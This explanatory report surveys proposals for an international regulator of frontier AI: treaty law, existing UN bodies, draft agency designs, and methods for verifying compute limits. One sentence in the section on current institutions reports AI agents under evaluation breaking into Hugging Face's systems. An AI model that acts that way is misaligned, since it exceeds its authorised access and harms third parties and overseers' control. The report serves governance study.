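# A global regulator for advanced AI: feasibility, states that refuse to take part, and the European Union as a model

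## What a global AI regulator would be, and what exists now

A global AI regulator would be an international body that can set binding rules for artificial intelligence, check whether states and companies follow them, and trigger consequences when they do not. No such body exists. Most proposals would cover only the most capable systems and leave others, such as translation apps and spam filters, to national law. Whether a regulator could work depends partly on the technology, since inspectors would have to find and measure what they regulate. It also depends on international law, which generally does not let a majority of states make laws for the rest.

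### Frontier models and the countries that build them

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence when its developer builds it. As the field advances, a model can fall behind the frontier within a year. Current frontier models write, reason and program, and companies increasingly run them as agents, which are systems that plan and use tools to pursue a goal.

Building an advanced AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. A language model begins as billions of adjustable numbers. In training, a computer feeds it a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next word with the actual word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next prediction, repeating this across trillions of words. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. An ordinary processor does a few of these at a time, while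 a specialised AI chip does thousands. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly the rate of a good data-centre chip of the mid-2020s, would need 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds, or nearly 8,000 years, to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Some 32,000 of these chips working together would need about three months.

The chips must exchange results constantly, so developers pack them into data centres with very fast internal connections and a large power supply. This helps a regulator because chips, unlike software, are physical, expensive and countable. Lawmakers can set a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a rule applies to a model's training.

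Few countries have the number of chips that advanced AI requires. According to the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a United Nations body of 40 experts, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, institutions in China 35, and the rest of the world 13. The United States also had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, against 15% for China and 10% for everyone else. Private firms built 91% of the notable models. "Notable" is a looser category than "frontier", so the model counts probably make frontier development look more widespread than it is. The cluster figures cover only machines that outsiders know about.

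Some steps in the supply chain are even more concentrated. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists three at which a single company has 80% or more of the world market: ASML in Europe makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, TSMC in East Asia manufactures the leading chips, and Nvidia in the United States designs them. Some governments without a leading AI developer therefore still have influence over the inputs. Most governments have neither a leading developer nor that influence. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), by Camelli and de Mooij of New York University, cites figures from the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency, showing that American and Chinese companies operate more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work, and that more than 150 countries have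 no such centres.

An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about nine-tenths of the computing power counted by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and all other governments together could cover only the remaining tenth. Expertise is concentrated too. According to the Panel, most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical staff to assess a frontier model, so an agency would have to recruit many of its inspectors from the places it would inspect.

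### How a treaty binds a state

States make international law mainly by consenting to it. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules for doing so, and its preamble describes free consent, good faith and *pacta sunt servanda* (agreements must be kept) as universally recognised principles.

Governments sign a treaty once negotiators have settled the text, but signing usually does not yet bind them to it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also keeps the official copies of several treaties. According to its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, a state that signs a treaty requiring ratification expresses a willingness to continue the process and must in good faith not defeat the treaty's object and purpose in the meantime. The state accepts the treaty as legally binding when it ratifies it. Domestic approval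 normally comes first, and in the United States a treaty in the constitutional sense needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A state that never signed can accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), a guide from Samoa's ombudsman.

Even a state that has ratified a treaty has no duties under it until it enters into force, and the treaty's text sets the condition for that. The Vienna Convention, adopted in May 1969, needed 35 ratifications or accessions and took effect in January 1980. The United Nations counts 119 parties to it, but the United States, which signed in 1970, has never ratified it. Negotiators can also require ratification by particular named states. This protects the others from being bound while a rival is not, but it lets any named state keep the treaty from taking effect.

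A state can join a treaty without accepting all of it by attaching a reservation, a statement that excludes or alters the effect of a provision for that state. It cannot do so if the treaty forbids reservations or if the reservation would be incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. In an AI treaty built around inspections, a reservation against inspections would probably be incompatible. No court automatically rules on this, so it is mostly up to the other parties to object.

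Many treaties also allow states to withdraw. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a party may do so on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The length of the notice would matter a good deal for AI, because the training run in the example above would also take three months.

Under Article 34 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. There are other ways to bind such a state, though none looks promising against a great power. A treaty rule can bind outsiders if it becomes customary law, meaning a general practice that states follow out of a sense of legal duty. But that often takes decades, and a state that persistently objects from the start is generally exempt. The UN Security Council can impose obligations on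 every UN member, because each accepted that power when it joined. But any of the council's five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto such a decision. A holdout state, meaning one that stays outside an agreement even though its conduct matters to the agreement's aim, is therefore very hard to bind against its will.

### Declarations, treaties, agencies and regulators

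People often use these words as if they were interchangeable, and a good deal of confusion about AI governance comes from that.

In a declaration, governments state what they intend or expect. It is normally soft law, so a state that ignores it may be embarrassed but breaches no legal duty. Whether a declaration is binding depends on whether the states meant to bind themselves. The title alone does not settle this, since the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* lists declarations among its key terms alongside conventions, charters and protocols.

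A treaty creates rules that are binding even if nobody can force a state to obey them. Many treaties, including the Council of Europe's convention on AI, have no inspectors.

An international agency is a permanent organisation with a staff, a budget and a mandate, usually set up by states through a treaty. Most do not regulate anyone. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, and that Chinese officials present it as a platform for cooperation on innovation. By that description, it would be an agency without regulatory powers.

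A regulator sets rules, checks compliance and sanctions breaches. A national aviation authority, for example, writes maintenance standards, inspects aircraft and grounds airlines that don't meet the standards. The EU AI Act provides for all three functions, but only for the EU's own market. Between states, different bodies tend to perform them. In the nuclear field, a treaty contains the rule against acquiring weapons, IAEA inspectors handle verification (checking that states do what they agreed to do), and only the Security Council can impose sanctions that bind all states. A global AI regulator could follow that pattern and refer breaches to another body for punishment. Checking has some value even without a penalty, because exposure can harm a government or company. Without checking, states would have to trust each other to follow the rules, and there is little trust between the United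 States and China, the two countries that matter most here.

### What exists now

On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies without a vote. Its resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), sets out their mandate, which covers only non-military AI.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any one country. It synthesises existing research in an annual report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and in shorter thematic briefs. It does none of a regulator's three jobs. In September 2026, a Panel brief assessed an incident in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the announcement of that brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI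 Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the experts warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee control over more capable agents. The Panel could publish that warning, but the resolution gives it no right to demand records from a developer or to enter a data centre.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested parties that lasts up to two days a year. Camelli and de Mooij call it a "non-negotiating format" and note that the UN gave it no new money from its regular budget. The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and delegations from 163 countries did, among more than 3,000 participants, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Dialogue too sets no rules, does not check compliance and imposes no penalties, and it is not clear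 that most governments want it to do these things. Tanner and colleagues report that in the written consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A second session is due in New York in May 2027. Its chairs are to seek "common understandings" among governments, and the General Assembly may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue.

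The AI summits are a separate series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, India. They mainly produce declarations and voluntary company commitments, so their rules are only soft law, and they have no way to check compliance. They also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the scientific evidence. The report predates the UN Panel and serves a similar function.

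The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023 under the Hiroshima AI Process. This is also soft rule-setting, but slightly stronger because it has a reporting framework through which companies describe how they apply the code. The companies report on themselves, so the framework provides disclosure but not verification. Political interest may be fading. Officials updated the framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found that the leaders' texts from the G7 summit at Évian a month later did not mention it.

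The national AI safety institutes come closest to checking. Britain founded the first in 2023 and now calls it the AI Security Institute. The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their staff test models for dangerous capabilities, often before release. Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, adding to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. But developers grant this access voluntarily. Under an American executive order of June 2026, they may give the government up to 30 days with a model before its release, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI judges that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The agreements do not allow CAISI to block a release, and no international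 body can penalise a developer for what an institute finds.

### Four claims about a global regulator

The case for and against going further rests on four claims, which people on both sides tend to run together:

- A binding agency could be built. Proposals such as the Call for Control of September 2026 depend on this, and it is largely a question of design: what powers the agency would need, and whether its inspectors could detect a forbidden training run.
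- Major states will refuse it. The United States has objected even to the Scientific Panel, saying that it will not "cede authority over AI to international bodies", as the Philippine newspaper Inquirer reported.
- Rules that are only partly observed still help. Human-rights declarations are the usual precedent, since governments have signed them, broken them and sometimes changed their conduct because of them.
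- A regional body can set rules for others in practice. The European Union is the test case, because companies that want its customers have to meet its requirements wherever they are based.

The claims are separate, and someone can accept both of the first two, because an agency may be technically workable but politically unachievable. In that case, the practical hope for international rules rests mostly on the other two claims.

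## Proposals for a binding international AI agency

Researchers, campaigners and companies have published dozens of designs for an international AI agency. Maas and Villalobos reviewed the literature in 2023 for the Legal Priorities Project, a research group, and counted 47 proposals for new AI institutions. They sorted the proposals by function into seven models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, responding to emergencies, doing joint research, and distributing benefits. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, a survey by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues from the same year, describes four models: a commission of experts, an organisation that sets standards and might monitor compliance, a partnership that spreads access to frontier systems, and a joint safety research project.

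People who want a binding agency often ask for "an IAEA for AI", after the agency that inspects nuclear sites. The phrase is ambiguous, since one speaker may mean inspectors with a right of entry and another a place where governments exchange safety advice. Maas and Villalobos list the IAEA as an example under three of their models (coordinating regulation, enforcing restrictions and responding to emergencies). Most proposals settle only some of the questions a complete design has to answer: who joins, who votes, what the rules forbid or license, who inspects, what happens after a breach, and how members treat states that refuse to join.

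### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

The most prominent request for an agency so far came from governments. On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement at the United Nations in New York. In the text, which stands in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three requests:

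- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

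UN members could satisfy the request for an institution just by holding talks about one. The signatories also ask companies for "mandatory" testing without saying who would require it. The statement creates no agency, specifies no thresholds and sets up no global testing regime (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). It also leaves open who would vote, what an inspector could demand, and what would happen to a state that refused.

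Developers can calculate how much computation a model's training will use before it starts, but they usually learn what the model can do only by testing it afterwards. An institution that convenes states once a model has crossed a capability threshold, rather than a compute threshold, would therefore meet when the model already exists.

The list published by the President of the Republic of Finland on 21 September has 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. But a day later, Stanciuc (2026) reported 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and other outlets reported 22 states. Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa were among the first signatories, but the United States, China, Britain and France were not. The statement remains open to more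 leaders.

Both sponsors have the IAEA in mind. Støre made the comparison, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). Stubb told Politico that he would prefer a similar body within the UN but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject it just for being under the UN. Enikos' *AI*, which relayed the interview, interpreted this as an allusion to President Trump's scepticism about the organisation. Støre hoped that the G7, and the G20 under Britain's coming presidency, would take up the idea. The sponsors had therefore not settled which organisation should host the agency or what powers it should have.

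UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the initiative the same day (WAM, *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models*, 2026). Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, who had signed the Call, went a little further in early October by raising the possibility of a treaty under the UN, according to Helsinki Times' *President Tokayev* (2026).

The next large declaration, on 9 November, did not move in that direction. President Macron of France initiated it, and governments and seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI, backed it (Prime Minister of Canada, *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security*, 2026). Stubb supported it too. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose known risks and plan ways to interrupt their models, but that the French communiqué gave no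 timetable and no sanctions. Governments can sign such texts quickly because they require little.

### Agencies that would set standards

In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both worked on the UN's advisory body on AI, propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency (IAIA), a name that echoes the IAEA's. It would maintain a global evidence base, support common standards for safety testing and incident reporting, help governments build regulatory capacity, and give them a trusted place to share information about frontier risks. They say it would not license every model, and they describe no penalties, so in practice it would have little power to compel compliance.

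Its main attraction is that it could start soon. Chesterman and Hall think waiting for unanimity would lead to paralysis, so they would begin with a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions, civil society and companies. They name Britain, France, Germany, Switzerland, Singapore, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states as candidates. They consider the United States and China indispensable in the long run but don't think either should be able to delay the start. On the UN Scientific Panel's figures, however, such a coalition would have at most a tenth of the computing power in the largest known clusters. It could write testing standards and train inspectors, but most of the models it worried about would be out of its reach.

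Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), also appeal to precedent in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026). They argue that governments have managed global risks from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases and must now do the same for AI. The OPCW is a useful alternative to the IAEA as a model. The nuclear treaty lets five states keep their weapons while the rest renounce them, whereas the chemical weapons treaty bans the weapons for all 193 parties. An AI treaty modelled on the nuclear one might leave the United States and China free to build frontier models while restraining everyone else. One modelled on the chemical weapons treaty would be harder to negotiate, but it would also restrain those two countries, where most of the development takes place.

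OpenAI has suggested starting with the great powers. In May 2026 it expressed support for a US-led governance body that China would join, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg. The body would develop safety benchmarks, share information about risks and vulnerabilities, and coordinate policy on high-risk deployments. The Express Tribune mentions no inspections, licences or penalties. In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a "simple framework" with a US-led forum, and Chesterman and Hall objected that his article left out the UN. OpenAI's proposal would bring in the two countries that matter most, provided that China accepts American leadership, but it would give most other countries little say. It also comes from a company the body would have to oversee.

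### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify jurisdictions, meaning countries or other territories with their own regulators. The organisation would set minimum standards for AI regulation and check whether each jurisdiction's laws and enforcement met them. Each jurisdiction's regulators would oversee individual companies.

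Members would enforce the certification system through trade. They would refuse to import products that contain AI, or whose supply chains use it, from uncertified jurisdictions, and would stop exporting critical inputs such as AI chips to those jurisdictions. Aviation has a partly similar system, in which a UN agency sets safety standards and audits national aviation authorities, and some governments restrict airlines whose home authority falls short.

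The design has two advantages over a central inspectorate. The organisation could stay fairly small, because national regulators would do the daily work, and governments would not have to let foreign officials into every laboratory. The design also treats a state that refuses to join as a trading partner with something to lose. This makes the members a club, which shares benefits among them and may put outsiders at a disadvantage.

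The trade rule would work best against countries that depend on the members. It would be a weak tool against the United States, because members who cut off trade might suffer more than their target. Customs officers would also struggle to apply the rule, since they can check a crate for AI chips but can't easily tell whether an uncertified model helped to design a car or write an accounting program. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could exempt its most dangerous project by giving it to the armed forces.

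### Draft treaties that would ban the largest training runs

The most detailed designs come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit organisation whose researchers believe that AI much more capable than people could cause human extinction. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a draft agreement between states in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). The agreement is meant to halt progress towards superintelligence, which the paper defines as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt would last until researchers have solved the critical safety problems, which could take decades.

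The draft would prohibit new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Scher and colleagues set these thresholds low because nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous model. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the draft would prohibit another training run of that size. People could keep using existing models.

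A second rule would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip, to be kept in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would reach 10²² FLOP in about 18 days, so their owner could evade the approval rule, but they would take about five years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP of a prohibited run.

Limits on computation lose their effect as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would fall below the 10²⁴ threshold in about 4.2 years. A single invention can speed this up. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of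 progress at that rate.

The draft would therefore also restrict research on more capable general AI and research that could undermine verification. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think governments could check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This looks like the weakest part of the plan, because a small team can develop an algorithm on a whiteboard and test it on a few machines, whereas a large training run needs a building full of chips.

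An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. Other powerful states could join the Council later. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly. They expect nearly all other countries to join under the influence of the two powers, with security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure as incentives. Members would begin with export controls on chips and chip-making equipment against countries that stay out. If a country still worked towards superintelligence, members would turn to diplomacy and economic sanctions, and eventually to other means of disrupting the project. The same measures would apply to a member caught cheating.

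Scher and colleagues answer several objections to their own plan:

- Governments could wait and stop later, when the danger is clearer. They reply that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people use it as well as how they train its successors, which would require far more intrusive checks.
- It would be enough to track newly made chips, because they will soon outnumber the old ones. The reply is that a secret project needs a certain number of chips, whatever share of the world's stock they make up. So the agreement has to cover existing chips too.
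- The plan could help authoritarian governments. They accept that monitoring chips and researchers creates this risk, but think that a few people in control of a superintelligence would be a bigger threat to freedom.

Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections might leak secrets, and that the agreement has no political support. They therefore suggest introducing it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. The case for the full plan depends largely on the risk of extinction from advanced AI. They argue that even a 10% chance justifies the plan, but a government that thinks the chance is tiny, or that a short pause would be enough to make advanced AI safe, has little reason to accept decades of restrictions.

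An earlier draft treaty, from September 2025, has similar aims but distributes power differently. It appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, so the two drafts are not independent of each other. Article III of the treaty would establish an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) with three organs:

- A Conference of the Parties, in which every member state has one vote, would set overall policy, adopt the budget and consider compliance problems.
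- An Executive Council of 15 would approve challenge inspections, which are inspections of suspected sites, and appoint the Director-General. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats, and the Conference would elect the other ten for two-year terms.
- A Technical Secretariat would have divisions for tracking chips, verifying how their owners use them and overseeing research controls.

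The five permanent members would have no veto under Article III, so eight of the fifteen council members could approve a challenge inspection of an American or Chinese data centre even if all five objected. Under the agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues, by contrast, the United States and China would initially be the only members of the Council. The ISIA arrangement is fairer to the rest of the world, but great powers would find it much harder to accept.

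Because the technology changes quickly, Article III would also let the Director-General act immediately if delay would pose a security risk. The Director-General could alter the compute thresholds, the size of the chip clusters under supervision or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. The Council would seek consensus for up to 24 hours and then decide by a majority of members present and voting.

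Some campaigners would ban superintelligence first and design the institution later. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that the United States should ban the development of superintelligence at home and then seek an international prohibition. Countries that joined would respond to those that didn't with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. Miotti doesn't say who would vote or who would inspect.

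| Design | Members and votes | What it forbids or licenses | Who checks | After a breach | Holdout states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAIA | A coalition of willing states at first; voting rules open | No bans; no licence for every model | Evaluators working to common standards | No penalty proposed | Coalition starts without them |
| US-led body (OpenAI) | Leading governments, including China; US leadership | Nothing reported beyond shared benchmarks | No inspections reported | No penalty reported | Tries to include China from the start |
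| Jurisdictional certification | States that meet minimum standards | Whatever the standards require of national law | National regulators check companies; the organisation checks regulators | Loss of certificate and trade | No chips from members; no sale of AI products to them |
| MIRI draft agreement | Open to all; US and China form the first Council | Bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP; approval above 10²² | Inspectors at chip sites, plus national intelligence agencies | Sanctions, then disruption | Export controls, sanctions, then disruption |
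| ISIA treaty, Article III | All parties in the Conference; 15 on the Council, one vote each | Limits on training, chip clusters and research | Technical Secretariat | Council reports to the Conference | Outside the scope of Article III |

### One training run under two designs

Imagine that a company plans the three-month training run from the earlier example, with 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,000 chips.

If the company's country had joined the MIRI draft agreement, inspectors would already have physical access to the cluster, because it is 2,000 times the size allowed outside monitored facilities. The company could not get permission, because its plan exceeds the limit a hundredfold. If it started anyway, the cluster would pass 10²² FLOP in about 13 minutes and 10²⁴ in under 22 hours. Monthly inspections would probably come too late, so the draft gives inspectors ongoing access. They would report the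 run on the first day, and the government would have to stop it. If the government protected the company instead, the other members would apply sanctions and might eventually disrupt the project. If the country had not joined, members would have tried to prevent the company from obtaining the 32,000 chips.

Under certification, the company would apply to its national regulator. The international standards might require tests, security measures or a licence for a run of this size, but would not necessarily forbid it. If the company went ahead without permission, the regulator would have to punish it under national law. The international organisation would step in only if the regulator failed to do its job. The organisation's auditors would investigate, the country would lose its certificate, and other members would stop sending it chips and buying its AI products.

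By then the company would probably have finished the run, since an audit of a whole regulatory system can take longer than three months. The 32,000 chips would also keep working after deliveries stopped. Certification gives governments a reason to regulate well over many years, and it can still be useful if it occasionally fails. If a single run could cause a catastrophe, an agency would need something closer to the permanent inspections in the MIRI draft, and members willing to act on the findings within hours.

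### One central body or several

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp drew on the history of other international regimes to examine whether to concentrate this work in one organisation. They found two main arguments for doing so. A central body can have more political authority than several smaller ones, and it is more efficient, because governments pay for one secretariat and send diplomats to one set of meetings. Efficiency matters most to small states, because a shared agency could give them experts they could not afford alone. Chesterman and Hall add that without common institutions many countries will import rules they had no part in making.

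A single agency would not necessarily have more authority than several bodies, because an agency gets its authority from its members. If the United States and China did not join, a single agency would have no more power over American and Chinese developers than several bodies would.

The main arguments against centralisation are that large organisations are slow and brittle. When the Call for Control came out, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights organisation in Berlin, said that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He would rather have the EU and the American government enforce existing laws, including those against computer attacks, and threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions. Governments could do this while they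 negotiate, so his argument is more a reason not to wait for a treaty than to do without one.

Supporters of an agency have proposed ways to avoid delay. Chesterman and Hall would begin with a coalition, Scher and colleagues would keep the Council small, and the ISIA treaty would let the Director-General act alone for 30 days. In each case fewer people decide, so the states left out have less reason to respect the result.

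Brittleness is harder to design around. An institution is brittle if it works under the conditions its founders expected but fails when they change. An agency built to count chips would struggle if developers found a way to make much more capable models with little computation, and Scher and colleagues admit that their plan depends on this not happening soon. Revising the thresholds helps only as long as computation remains a good measure of danger. Politics can also break an institution, since a two-member council may be unable to decide anything if its members quarrel over trade or Taiwan. If there are several institutions, the others can continue when one fails.

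Cihon, Maas and Kemp also describe a tension between wide participation and strict rules, which the current proposals illustrate. Leaders from 20 countries and the Commission signed the Call for Control on its first day, though it binds none of them. The MIRI draft would impose strict, binding rules on its members, but no government has adopted it.

One drawback of having several bodies is that governments can take an issue to whichever forum suits them. They can already choose among the UN Dialogue, the AI summits, the G7 and the new organisation in Shanghai. Cihon, Maas and Kemp think that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than leaving the work divided.

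That points towards a narrow agency. The UN Panel could continue to handle scientific assessment, and the national AI institutes could keep developing tests through their existing network. A treaty body would then do only the tasks that require binding powers, especially supervising very large training runs. It would not need all of those powers at first. As a note to the ISIA treaty points out, states founded the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave it new functions. An AI agency could likewise begin with standards and voluntary inspections, but frontier models can change a great deal in one year, so waiting a decade for further powers may be too slow.

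## How an agency would inspect and enforce

In a state that has joined the treaty and agreed to inspections, an agency supervising large training runs would have to discover a breach in time, and someone would then have to act on it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the technical work into three problems: tracking every new AI chip to a monitored site, finding the chips that already exist, and making sure that nobody uses monitored chips for forbidden work. They compared eight proposals and found that they concentrate on chips already under monitoring. But they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls.

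### Declaring and counting chips

The state would start by declaring where its data centres are, who owns them, how many chips they hold and which large training runs their operators plan. Nuclear safeguards start in a similar way, with an itemised list of the nuclear material at each facility. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, assesses 24 of the IAEA's tools and suggests a confidential "Hardware Inventory Report" as the equivalent for data centres. Operators presumably know what equipment they own, so they could write such reports now, but Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low because no agency has the power to demand them. A declaration contains only what the state chooses to disclose, but it commits the state to figures that inspectors can check.

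An agency could check declarations against suppliers' shipping records, since there are few chip manufacturers and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research organisation Epoch AI has already used public information to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. In a search limited to large sites, it matched only 15% of the chips to particular facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, about 30 times the 32,000 in the earlier example.

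Satellites can help find undeclared data centres. They reliably reveal those that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s, but smaller ones are much harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this figure rests on a single open study, and that a determined state might conceal a larger site. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 chips would take more than nine months to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP but only three days to complete one of 10²⁴, the limit in the MIRI draft. A treaty that restricted only the very largest runs would therefore be much easier to verify.

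Inspectors could also use a chip's response time to help verify its location. A server in a known place sends the chip a coded request and times the response. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, graded 20 such mechanisms on a four-point scale from deployable to speculative, and rated the software version of this one "near-term", the second-best category. He cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method works only if the secret key stored in each chip stays secret, and current chips may not be able to protect it from a government.

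On-site inspection needs no new technology. Inspectors would count the chips, compare the count with the declaration, and install seals and cameras that show whether anyone has moved the chips. Scher and Thiergart think these inspections could start immediately if governments allow access (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024).

The number of sites looks manageable. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. But IAEA inspectors averaged only about ten days per facility that year, so an AI agency would also need cameras,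 sensors or resident inspectors at the largest sites.

### Checking what the chips do

A chip count doesn't show whether the chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips do and inspectors verify it. The operator then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run.

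The precision inspectors need depends on the threshold. In a year, the 32,000-chip cluster provides about 280 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 69 million of them, or 25%, whereas a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take 0.7 million, or 0.25%. Inspectors could rule out the larger run even if they could not account for a fifth of the chip-hours, but to rule out the smaller one they would have to account for more than 99.75%. They can leave even less unaccounted for if several sites can share one training run, which is why Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres.

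Inspectors could check the register by repeating a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. They would need a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak the model or the data, which Scher and Thiergart say would be hard to achieve.

Sensors would reveal less but intrude less. Power meters, which are available now, show how hard a cluster is working. Software can also use power and network readings to recognise AI training. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model under cooperative conditions, but nobody has systematically tested such software against operators who want to mislead it. Research on finer measurements has barely begun. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current in a single Nvidia H200 chip rather than in a working data centre.

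Another idea is to record the traffic entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a gateway device that would store time-stamped digital fingerprints of all this traffic. If inspectors asked later, the operator would have to show that the declared work matched the fingerprints. Inspectors could therefore detect undeclared work without reading the data. So far, the device is only a schematic design.

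The most informative meter would be inside the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for the operations it performs, but engineers designed them for debugging, and Ansari considers them weak evidence when an operator is uncooperative. He cites an estimate that secure meters would take leading chip firms 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are more optimistic about the eventual result. They describe six largely independent verification layers: features inside the chips, network taps, external sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. They argue that a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, but that states should combine several. They found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but they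 admit that operators could probably circumvent the chip and sensor layers until research advances substantially. For now, an agency would have to rely mainly on visits, records, whistleblowers and staff interviews.

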